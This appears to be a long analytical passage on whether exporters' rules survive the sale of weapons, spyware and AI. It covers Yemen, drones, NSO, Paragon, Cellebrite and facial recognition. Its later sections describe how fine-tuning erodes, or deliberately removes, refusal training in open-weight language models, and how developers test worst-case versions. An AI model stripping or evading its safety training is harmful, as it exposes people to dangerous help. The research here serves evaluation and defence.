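An exporter could try to send its rules along with its weapons. The United States tried this with the Saudi-led coalition that began bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen in March 2015. The coalition relied mainly on crewed jets, but the same six safeguards apply to bombs dropped by pilots.

The first American advisers were about two dozen officers in a planning cell in Riyadh. Their mandate did not include civilian casualties, according to Lewis (2019) in *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*, although US Central Command has since said they gave advice on the subject. As civilian casualties rose, the State Department sent Lewis himself to advise the coalition from October 2015. Saudi commanders were receptive and brought their rules of engagement closer to American practice. They also set up a team to investigate bad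 strikes, with US and British help.

This seemed to work for a few months. Between the end of 2015 and a ceasefire in April 2016, the coalition hit the most troubling types of target less often, and the overall level of harmful or questionable strikes fell moderately. The Americans closed the planning cell during the ceasefire. When the fighting resumed in August, the coalition hit a hospital, a school and a potato chip factory within weeks, and Lewis judged that problematic strikes had returned to about their level before the advice began. In September the State Department stopped giving technical advice on reducing civilian harm.

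Lewis was assessing his own work, and a lull in the war could explain part of the dip. The evidence is still unusually useful because the aircraft, the bombs and the enemy stayed roughly the same while the rules changed. The most likely explanation is that imported rules reduce harm while someone is there to press for them, but a few months of mentoring is not enough to make following them a habit.

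American officials also gave the coalition lists of sites not to strike. US officials said at the time that one of the listed sites was a bridge on the main food-aid route to Sana'a. Coalition aircraft destroyed it in August 2016. A list kept in an office may never reach the pilot. Lewis recommends showing protected sites on the cockpit display and sending updates over the aircraft's data links. He adds that modern aircraft sensors don't always pick up the hospital markings that humanitarian law prescribes.

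In August 2018, the coalition bombed a school bus in a market and killed dozens of children. Third-party investigators identified the weapon as a US-supplied guided bomb. The coalition had believed that the bus carried men responsible for a missile attack. It later admitted "mistakes in compliance with the rules of engagement" but still insisted that the bus was a legitimate target, so the disagreement about what counts as a target remained.

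The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, later tried to establish what US military support to Saudi Arabia and the UAE had achieved. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) values that support at $54.6 billion or more between 2015 and 2021. It also reports that American instructors taught the law of armed conflict at the Saudi War College four times between 2017 and 2020, and that the US Air Force ran quarterly seminars on reducing civilian harm from October 2018.

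The United States, however, sold the bombs years before it sold much of the method for using them carefully. Saudi Arabia's purchase of targeting training that covers collateral-damage estimation took effect in January 2020, nearly five years into the bombing. The UAE's equivalent began in August 2019. The Pentagon did not adopt a policy that sales of air-to-ground munitions must account for the buyer's ability to target responsibly until November 2019.

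GAO found that the Defense Department had not fully measured the training's effect, so nobody can say how many lives it saved. GAO also found that neither the Defense Department nor the State Department could show that it had investigated any possible misuse of American equipment. The State Department disputed the overall conclusion and said it had documented its oversight (WTOP, 2022). Successive administrations had argued that they were tracking casualties and helping the coalition reduce them through better targeting (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Lewis's few good months give that argument some support, but the government's records don't show whether it was true for the rest of the war.

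### Would fewer civilians have died without the drones?

The death toll in a war fought with imported drones doesn't show the effect of the sale, though critics of drone exports tend to treat it that way, because nobody can compare it with the toll in the same war without the drones. A buyer without a TB2 drone might have used artillery or old jets. In earlier wars, Sudan's air force rolled bombs out of the back of cargo planes. A drone that can watch a house for six hours and then hit one room is, in principle, a great improvement on these methods.

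The number of civilians a force kills is the number of strikes it carries out multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force without drones makes 40 strikes a year and kills an average of five civilians in each, or 200 in total. Drones cut the deaths per strike to two, but they are cheap, put no pilot at risk, and reach places the old aircraft couldn't, so the force now makes 150 strikes a year and kills 300 civilians. Total deaths rise by 50% even though deaths per strike fall by 60%. In this example, drones increase total deaths if the force uses them for more than 100 strikes a year.

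Exporters and operators who praise the precision of drones are referring to civilian harm per strike (c), and they may well be right that it is low. Their critics are mostly concerned with total civilian harm, which also depends on the number of strikes (N). *Death on Delivery* measures neither N nor c, so it can't settle the argument, but Drone Wars UK has good reason to ask exporting states to investigate and publish what their drones have done.

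The best evidence that N matters comes from Sudan. In just over two weeks from 20 October 2026, the UN attributed 29 drone strikes on power and fuel sites across 11 states to the RSF, many of them far from the front. The RSF has no conventional air force, so without drones it could have shelled towns near its lines but could not have blacked out cities hundreds of kilometres away. Those distant strikes probably would not have happened without drones. Some deaths in besieged towns might have happened anyway, because artillery was within range.

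A second objection is that the exporters' own rules have failed too. By March 2013 Pakistan's government estimated that US drones had killed at least 400 civilians there, according to the archive of Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes. The CIA flew those drones with American crews, lawyers and intelligence. An importer that fully copied US practice of that period would have copied those errors too.

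That objection refutes the idea that a drone is safe in its maker's hands and becomes dangerous abroad, but it is weaker against the claim that rules matter. In May 2013 President Obama announced that the United States would authorise a strike only with "near certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. According to a report in the Airwars archive, the CIA appeared to have cut civilian deaths in Pakistan by early 2015, but the US record in Yemen had not improved in the same way. The United States used similar aircraft in both countries, so the aircraft can't explain the difference, though fewer strikes and better local intelligence may explain some of it.

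### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The weapons discussed so far have crews that choose the target. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there, described a possible exception. It wrote that during fighting in 2020, combat drones or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and uses onboard image recognition. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

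The panel did not establish that a machine had decided on its own to kill a person, although news reports around the world presented this as the first time that had happened. The panel's sentence names two kinds of weapon without specifying which hit whom, and the panel reported no death from a Kargu-2. It described what the weapon's software allowed, but presented no flight log or video showing that the crew had switched on the autonomous mode that day. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The panel's account is decent evidence that the weapon had reached Libya despite the embargo, but weak evidence of an autonomous killing.

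If buyers do come to use such weapons in autonomous mode, the table of safeguards will change, because target definition and identification will be partly inside the aircraft, as categories the developer trained the software to recognise. Some rules will then transfer with the weapon, but they will be the developer's or the first customer's, fixed before the buyer's war began. They may not suit a force that uses the same trucks as its enemy or faces fighters who dress like farmers. The buyer's officers can read and argue about their own rules of engagement, but they can't read a trained model's target definition. They would have to infer it from tests on their own ground, which are complicated by rare events and rely on guesswork about the enemy.

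## Do surveillance vendors' limits on use hold after the sale?

Unlike drone exporters, which rarely tell customers whom to attack, companies that sell surveillance tools to governments limit whom their customers may watch. Some can also disable their product remotely. These companies are therefore a good test of whether a vendor's rules can hold after a sale at all.

Much of the public evidence concerns three companies founded in Israel. NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that government operators install remotely on a phone to read its contents. Paragon Solutions sells a rival called Graphite. Cellebrite sells tools that police connect to a seized phone to try to get past its lock and copy its contents. None of these is mainly an AI product, but the same problem is more acute with exported facial recognition.

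### The five usual controls

NSO has described its controls in unusual detail. The first is vetting. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), the company's staff combine published indices of human rights, corruption and the rule of law into a country score from 1 to 100. NSO won't sell to countries that score below 25, a minimum it raised from 20 in 2021. Countries just above the minimum can still qualify with extra safeguards, such as training or on-site audits. NSO turned down about 10% of potential new sales between 2021 and 2023 over human rights concerns.

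The *contract* allows customers to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crime. Customers also promise not to target anyone for their political opinions, and not to target officials of foreign governments. NSO then needs an *export licence* from Israel's defence ministry, which makes its own assessment and has refused several applications. (Licensing covers only products that appear on an export-control list.)

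After the sale, NSO relies on investigating complaints. Its lawyers check whether the accused agency is a customer and had the tool at the time, then ask the agency to explain itself. Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's activity that the customer cannot alter, but NSO may read it only with the customer's permission. NSO can also suspend a customer by remotely shutting down its whole system, including when the customer refuses to cooperate.

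Vetting and licensing are based on a government's past record. Investigations start only when somebody complains. NSO doesn't know whom its customers are targeting, so apart from a few automatic blocks, nobody outside the buyer's government checks a target before the operator infects their phone.

### Who decides what counts as terrorism?

NSO's definitions are better than one might expect, and exclude, for example, surveillance meant to spare a government embarrassment or hide its wrongdoing. But the buyer's own police, prosecutors and judges decide how the definitions apply to a particular person. NSO's list of serious crimes includes "financial crimes", so a government that wants to watch a newspaper editor can open a tax-fraud case against her and get a local judge to sign the warrant. On paper, the operator has then targeted a suspect in a serious crime. To object, NSO would have to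 conclude from abroad, probably without the case file, that the charge was a pretext.

Cellebrite's limit depends even more explicitly on the buyer's law. In *Response Requested*, the company's reply to accusations about Russia, Gee (2026) wrote that the company licenses its technology only for "legally authorized uses". That condition can exclude little in a country like Jordan, where a 2023 cybercrime law punishes online content that incites "sedition" without defining the word. A separate article of the law, on false news and defamation, led to 2,928 prosecutions in about a year.

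In *From Protest to Peril*, Al-Shawareb, Marczak and colleagues (2026) examined phones that Jordanian authorities had seized from activists and later returned. The researchers work with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance. One phone with traces of Cellebrite's software belonged to a human rights defender whom a court fined 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) for posts on X that criticised Arab countries' policies towards Israel. In another case, the police needed to know only whether one Facebook account was on the phone, but they used a method that copies far more data.

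The researchers call this abuse because it breaches human rights treaties that Jordan has ratified. But the police were enforcing a Jordanian statute, so they may well have stayed within a licence for legally authorised use. If they did, there was no purpose violation (use for a purpose the transfer agreement doesn't allow), and the vendor's limit held without protecting anyone.

Buyers can define "terrorism" just as loosely. Russia has applied the label to the Russian Anti-War Committee, a group that peacefully opposes the invasion of Ukraine, according to Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026). If a contract permits surveillance only for terrorism but lets the buyer define the word, a Russian agency could watch every member of the committee without breaching the contract.

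### Whom Pegasus customers targeted

In 2019 WhatsApp found that attackers had used its service to try to infect about 1,400 devices with NSO's spyware. WhatsApp's head said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, according to AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). That is at least roughly one target in 14, though many of the others may have been genuine suspects.

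Most later cases came from forensic work, in which researchers search a phone's records for traces of an infection. The Citizen Lab and its partners have identified 39 cases of Pegasus targeting in Jordan between 2019 and 2023, with lawyers, activists and journalists among the victims. Amnesty International found that Pegasus had hacked the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a few days after his murder in 2018. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* reports NSO's denial that its technology was used against Khashoggi or the relatives the journalists had named. In February 2025, according to The Record, Amnesty reported that two Serbian journalists had been targeted with Pegasus, the third time in two years that it had documented such targeting in Serbia.

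Forensic evidence of this kind is good for identifying the spyware but much less useful for determining which agency was using it. NSO can therefore dispute a case, or quietly drop a customer, without the public learning which government was responsible.

NSO also built some limits into the software. For years it said that Pegasus could not infect phones with American numbers. In December 2021, Reuters reported that Apple had warned at least nine US State Department employees that their iPhones had been hacked with NSO's spyware. The employees worked in Uganda or on Ugandan affairs, and their phones had foreign numbers.

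The block had not malfunctioned. It depended on whether a number had the American country code, whereas the US government cared about who was using the phone. A diplomat in Washington nearly always has an American number. If the same diplomat moves to Kampala and gets a local SIM card, the block no longer covers their phone, even though nobody has tampered with Pegasus.

NSO Group says Pegasus now compares each target with a list of blocked devices and uses an email check that is meant to protect certain government officials and military personnel. Reuters reported that the employees in Uganda had linked their Apple accounts to State Department email addresses, so a check of this kind might have caught them. It would not protect a Ugandan reporter with an ordinary email account. At the end of 2023, NSO was also planning to block the numbers of registered journalists. This would help some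 journalists but miss many freelancers, and in some countries the government decides who gets registered.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in a California federal court in October 2019. The court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business. It appealed, and in December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190.

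In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the order and asked Hamilton to hold it in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that an investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, had found 23 new accounts whose registration patterns and connections resembled earlier NSO testing. WhatsApp withheld the details because spyware companies could use them to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled on 16 October 2026 that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence", and that it had taken a calculated risk by holding so much back. Other outside investigators could face the same choice between proving a violation and keeping their detection methods secret.

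Even WhatsApp's court victory over NSO did not enforce NSO's own limits on use. WhatsApp sued over computer fraud and breaches of its terms of service, so the injunction protects a kidnapper's WhatsApp account as much as a journalist's.

The judgment is also small compared with the revenue at stake. NSO says that suspending or terminating six customers cost it $57 million, about 13 times the judgment. The company deserves some credit for giving up that revenue, but the size of the loss also shows how strong its incentive is to keep a doubtful customer.

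### Cutting off Italy, Serbia and Russia

| | Paragon in Italy | Cellebrite in Serbia | Cellebrite in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the suspected misuse | WhatsApp | Amnesty International | An Israeli lawyer and the newspaper *Haaretz* |
| What the vendor could see | System logs, if Italy agreed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What the vendor did | Ended the contracts, by its own account | Stopped the relevant customers' use | Announced an immediate end to sales and licences |
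| Time from exposure to action | Less than a week | 71 days | Months |

Paragon was the quickest vendor to act. It ended its contract with Italy within a week of WhatsApp's disclosure, in early 2025, that Paragon's Graphite spyware had targeted dozens of people, according to the *Guardian* report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy*. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and founders of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea.

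Paragon and the Italian authorities disagree about who ended their relationship and why. A government minister denied in February 2025 that Paragon had ended it, according to ANSA's *Govt has already provided all Paragon declassified info* (2025). In June COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies, reported that the agencies had ended the contracts themselves. Paragon replied that it had offered a way to find out whether its system had targeted Cancellato, and had cut Italy off when the authorities declined. COPASIR denied knowing of any such offer, according to Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025).

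Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* reports that the contracts barred the agencies from targeting journalists or human rights activists, and that COPASIR found no breach. COPASIR also confirmed that the agencies had spied on two of the rescue group's founders, but accepted that they did so over suspected links to irregular migration and not because the men were activists. The buyer had again decided which category its targets belonged to. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) questions how far the committee should have trusted Graphite's own record of what its operators did.

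Nobody has publicly established who targeted Cancellato. Paragon evidently could not check the logs without Italy's help. It may have prevented further misuse by leaving, but it also gave up most of its leverage to get an answer.

Amnesty International (2024) found that Serbian police had used Cellebrite's tool to unlock the phone of a journalist, Slaviša Milanov, and that spyware was installed on the phone while the police had it. Cellebrite did not supply the spyware. Cellebrite (2024) said on 16 December that it was investigating, and more than two months later, on 25 February 2025, it announced that it had stopped the relevant customers from using its products. On 25 December, during the investigation, the authorities detained a student activist, and Amnesty later found that somebody had misused Cellebrite's tool on his phone too, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use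 of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025). The tool kept working during the review, although a review of that length may be fair to a customer.

Cellebrite's decision to cut off Serbia was also rare. *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that the company dismissed similar allegations from Jordan and Kenya and would not commit to an investigation. Weak evidence is unlikely to be the reason. In Jordan, the Citizen Lab matched traces on phones to files that Cellebrite had digitally signed, and the police named the product in their own technical reports. Cellebrite replied that its policy is not to comment on specifics.

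Russian authorities kept using Cellebrite's tool after the company announced on 18 March 2021 that it was ending sales in Russia and halting licences immediately. Three months later, interior ministry experts used it to copy the iPhone 12 of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist whom a court later sentenced to four years in prison. The evidence is strong because Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* combines traces from the phone with the ministry's own forensic report.

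Microsoft could withdraw cloud services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 because it ran the computers. The core features of Cellebrite's tools work without an internet connection, so ending a contract did not necessarily disable a device already in a police laboratory. Cellebrite maintains that any use after March 2021 was unauthorised and that the technology left in Russia is now obsolete. It may be obsolete today, since an old tool opens fewer phones each year, but that did not protect Pivovarov, whose phone was a current model at the time. Access Now also cites a Russian rights group's finding that officials may have obtained software updates years after the company left.

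### A camera network with a new watchlist

For each new target, spyware customers must do something that the vendor could in principle log. Facial recognition buyers are less constrained. The software turns each passing face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for everyone on a watchlist, and raises an alert when two are similar enough. An officer can search for someone new by uploading a photograph. This requires no retraining or new licence, and the vendor may never find out.

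Uganda's police bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government promoted it as a response to violent crime. In November 2020, protests broke out after the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate. The police then said they were using the cameras to track down people involved. Some of those people may have committed violent crimes, and the police did not publish their watchlist, so outsiders can't tell how many were ordinary protesters. It is also unclear how much the police relied on the software and how much on officers watching recordings.

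Control of a watchlist can also pass to someone else without a sale. Human Rights Watch reported that Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, had switched on 335 cameras in December 2020, with software to alert the authorities to anyone on a wanted list. The army seized power less than two months later, which left it in control of both the cameras and the list. Human Rights Watch was warning of a danger and had not, at that point, traced a particular arrest to the system.

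Lengthening the list makes the system less accurate as well as more intrusive. If comparisons are roughly alike, the expected number of false alerts is:

faces seen × people on the watchlist × false-match rate per comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras see 100,000 faces a day, the police watchlist has 100 murder suspects on it, and one comparison in 10 million produces a false match. The police get about one false alert a day and can check it properly. If they add 9,900 people who attended a protest, they get about 100 false alerts a day, even though the software is unchanged and the vendor's figure of one in 10 million is still correct.

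### How much misuse does vetting prevent?

Vendors answer these cases by saying that vetting stops most bad sales and suspension deals with the rest. They have a point, and the public record almost inevitably understates it. Cellebrite says it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020, but a dissident in one of them will never learn that her phone stayed locked because of a compliance decision. Police who use Pegasus to find a kidnapper usually keep that secret too. Because so many successes are hidden, comparing known scandals with known successes would not give a meaningful failure rate.

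NSO's own figures are more informative but not very reassuring. The company reported 56 customers at the end of 2023 and had suspended or terminated six in the preceding years because it found possible systematic misuse. That is about one in ten, among governments that NSO had agreed to supply. Some of the six may have bought Pegasus before the company tightened its vetting, and a finding of possible misuse isn't proof. But the six include only customers whose conduct came to NSO's attention.

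NSO Group acknowledges that the "vast majority" of recent allegations of misuse came from external sources, including the media and human rights groups. It received 39 reports through its external channels between 2021 and 2023 and opened 19 investigations. Suspension may work well once misuse is found, but this system depends on unpaid investigation by the people the spyware is designed to evade.

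NSO credits its compliance programme for a fall in the number of reports of misuse. The fall could mean less misuse, but it could also mean that the spyware leaves fewer traces, so outsiders detect a smaller share of violations. Later figures don't settle the question. NSO opened three investigations in 2024 and cut ties with one customer, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, and its next report gave no such figures.

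A random audit would be much better evidence. If an independent auditor randomly sampled 300 Pegasus installations and found that every one complied with the contract, the true share of violations would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule that applies to product tests. The auditor would need to see the case files and apply the contract's definition of terrorism instead of the buyer's. NSO already has an unalterable log to sample from, and it could make access a condition of sale. Governments would probably resist, since the log identifies the targets of secret investigations. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* reports that Italian intelligence did not take up Paragon's proposal to check the logs in the Cancellato case, even though that check concerned only one phone.

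## What does fine-tuning do to the safety training of an open-weight model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has even less control than NSO, because it can't ask for a customer's log or shut down the customer's system. Its own filters don't automatically come with the download, so the main protection a new holder receives is the model's safety training, which the holder can weaken without meaning to.

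Developers train a language model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of which explains how to do harmful things. Then the developer trains it on examples of good answers, and often on people's choices between pairs of answers. Some of the examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal, which makes the model more likely to refuse such requests but leaves most of the harmful knowledge in its weights.

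Fine-tuning starts from those weights. Suppose a company has 5,000 old conversations between customers and its support staff, and wants a model that answers as the staff did. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = average of −log P(answer | question) over the company's examples

The same parameters produce both the support answers and the refusals, so an adjustment that improves the answers can disrupt the refusals. If no fine-tuning example contains a dangerous request, the loss is the same whether or not the model would still refuse one, so training does not restore the refusals.

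### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Some people remove safety training on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues also think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, though some developers try to build models that resist it. A warning or a retest could help the company with the support conversations, which doesn't know what it has made, but neither would stop someone who wants the refusals gone.

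Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, general-purpose questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found the same in two newer small models and tested whether training itself was the cause. When they fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost far less of its caution than when they used answers written by people. So the damage seems to come mainly from new content or a new style of answer.

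### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often two mid-sized open models gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by another language model. The rates were 6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they rose to 75% and 64%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection, because versions that started at 0% ended between 60% and 86%.

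The paper describes the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. That is fair for Qwen, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74% to 70%, but Llama's fell from 69% to 55%, and a company would probably notice that and train more gently. A gentler method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With this method, Llama's unsafe rate was only 2% after 100 examples but 45% after 5,000, while its knowledge score was still 65%. This is a more realistic danger than the headline figure because the model still seems to work. Qwen's unsafe rate reached only 9% under the same conditions, so the choice of model also matters a great deal.

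Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still recognise a harmful request but no longer act on it. They restored 97% of the safe version's preference for refusing by copying its final-layer activity into the fine-tuned version at the start of a reply. They also measured sensitivity to small changes in the weights. A single direction of change accounted for 49% of this sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning made the last layer about 11 times as sensitive for refusals but only 1.2 times as sensitive for science questions. If refusing depends on so few directions, a small change to the weights can disrupt it while leaving most other abilities intact.

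A company can't reliably avoid this by screening its data. Even when Guo and colleagues chose the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training, the unsafe rate still exceeded 50%.

A safety test early in fine-tuning can also mislead. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B throughout fine-tuning on harmless data. At first the weights drifted quickly in a direction associated with harmful answers, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed and the score dropped below 1. A developer who had tested the model just after the fast drift would have seen a slightly worse score and probably continued.

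### What a refusal rate misses

The harm from a dangerous request depends on whether the model complies and on how useful its answer is. A refusal rate measures only whether it complies. Fraser and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models technically complied with requests for hate speech but wrote something essentially harmless. In one of the two model families they studied, compliance rose while the average toxicity of the answers barely changed, though in the other the answers became more toxic.

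Automated judges also introduce errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter answered the unsafe requests the same way. The safety classifier labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can do little harm and the replies reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

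Their other results were also less alarming than those of Guo and colleagues. Safety usually worsened in the first or second pass through the training data and then improved. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. The lighter training method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used throughout may explain part of the difference. But they also used different requests and a different judge, and they found that changing either could change the conclusion.

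Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the models' compliance with unsafe requests ranged from 73% to 82%. Several teams have seen harmless fine-tuning badly weaken refusals in several model families, which is strong evidence that it can happen, but the evidence for any particular percentage is weak. One can't sensibly compare 75% from one study with 45% from another.

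### What happened to public derivatives

All of these researchers made their own fine-tuned models, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four popular small base models, filtered them by keyword, had a language model score their documentation, and picked a varied group by hand from the best-documented ones. The main comparison covers derivatives of only two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

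They ran 15 public benchmarks and converted the results into four scores, where higher is better. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The table gives the average change in percentage points from the official instruction-trained model, with the range in brackets.

| | Llama-3.2-1B, 7 derivatives | Qwen3-1.7B, 4 derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | −3.1 (−14.2 to +6.2) | +0.7 (−13.5 to +18.5) |
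| Resisting requests for cyberattack help | −0.6 (−29.9 to +16.2) | −2.3 (−15.8 to +8.2) |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.4 (−2.0 to +12.6) | −20.1 (−29.7 to −9.0) |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.0 (−12.5 to −1.9) | −9.2 (−16.9 to −0.6) |

Han and Takahashi report a larger average safety loss for Llama, 4.9 points, because they also count the version from before instruction training. The table leaves that version out because it isn't a derivative of the official model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, most of which comes from one derivative that fell 14 points.

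These averages cover only 11 derivatives, none chosen at random, so they can't show what a typical download is like. The selection favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some that their makers had tried to make unsafe. Both base models are also very small by current standards, though Han and Takahashi ran smaller checks on models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters.

The ranges are more useful than the averages because some derivatives became much less safe while others became safer, and the purpose of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict which. A Llama derivative whose maker tried to remove its refusals lost 2 points on harmful requests, while one fine-tuned for ordinary coding lost 3. A Qwen derivative built to operate other software gained 18 points, but it also lost 30 points on harmless requests, so some of that gain may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

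Safety also varies among specialised models. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found weakened safety in models for code and mathematics, whereas a medical model remained well aligned. Treating every derivative as unsafe would be wrong fairly often, but a buyer can't tell which ones are safe without testing.

### Repairs

If fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm mostly intact, restoring its refusals should take few examples, and in laboratory tests it did. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the unsafe rate back to 0% after their smallest fine-tuning runs, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. General ability mostly held up, although one version of the model lost about 11 points on a reading test.

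Han and Takahashi propose a repair for people who have a derivative model but lack the money or data to retrain it. They compute a small correction from the official model, once for each model family, and add it to the weights of any derivative in that family to strengthen refusals. Across the Llama group, the correction raised the average score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. Across all four scores, it recovered only about 55% of the loss for Llama and about 36% for Qwen, where some versions also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

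These results may overstate how well the repair works. Han and Takahashi built the repair using some questions from a set of benchmarks and tested it on other questions from the same benchmarks, so they don't know how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of request. They also didn't test it against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works.

A repair can also ruin the ability the buyer wanted. Some methods use a second, well-behaved model to influence each word as the specialised model writes. When Gan and colleagues tried one such method on a mathematics model, its accuracy fell from 79% to 28% with one choice of second model. In most of the wrong answers, the model had reached the right number but kept writing. Their own method influences the model's internal activity instead, so the model can still stop when it has finished.

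A repair may not last, because the next holder may fine-tune the model again. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for detecting and repairing losses of safety training, says it is still unknown whether repairs survive repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

### What the base model's score is worth to a downloader

In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes detailed safety scores. On the harder of two tests, for example, the larger model responded safely to 69% of requests about non-violent illicit activity. OpenAI warns that businesses may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. It calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems.

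The 69% figure is for gpt-oss-120b itself, and a derivative's figure could be higher or lower. It can still help someone choose a base model. It also gives anyone who downloads a derivative a baseline for their own test, since a large fall would show that something had gone wrong during fine-tuning.

The downloader has to test the exact file it will run, with its own instructions and settings. Similarity to the base model is not enough to establish safety. Han and Takahashi compared the internal pattern associated with refusal in each derivative and its base, and found that a near-perfect match did not guarantee a small loss of safety. Testing a sister model isn't enough either, because Fraser and colleagues' results varied widely with the random seed.

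No system ensures that anyone does this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI models, notes that one approved release can produce any number of derivatives that would have failed the same evaluation. With each generation of derivatives, the model in use can differ more from the one that was tested.

This retest is much easier than most of those described earlier, because a tester can write 300 dangerous requests in a few days or use a public set, while a border force can't gather 300 smugglers for a trial. If the requests are independent and the model refuses all 300, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it complies with less than about 1% of requests of that kind. Requests in another language, or at the end of a long conversation, need a separate test.

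### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can't test every derivative of its model, but it can try to make the most dangerous one itself and test that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They then made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

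The claim they were testing has a different form from an ordinary safety assurance. Let C be a model's measured ability to help with a severe harm, and let C* be the level the developer considers too dangerous. The claim is:

C(S′) < C* for every version S′ that an attacker with budget B can make from S

This claim doesn't refer to the buyer's operators, rules or settings, so if it is true, it stays true when a stranger downloads the model, as long as the stranger's resources don't exceed B. It is a version of the inability argument that Barrett and colleagues thought would be very useful to buyers.

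The hostile biology version scored below o3, an OpenAI model that was not openly available, on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. The cybersecurity version improved little and also stayed below o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company concluded that the hostile versions fell short too.

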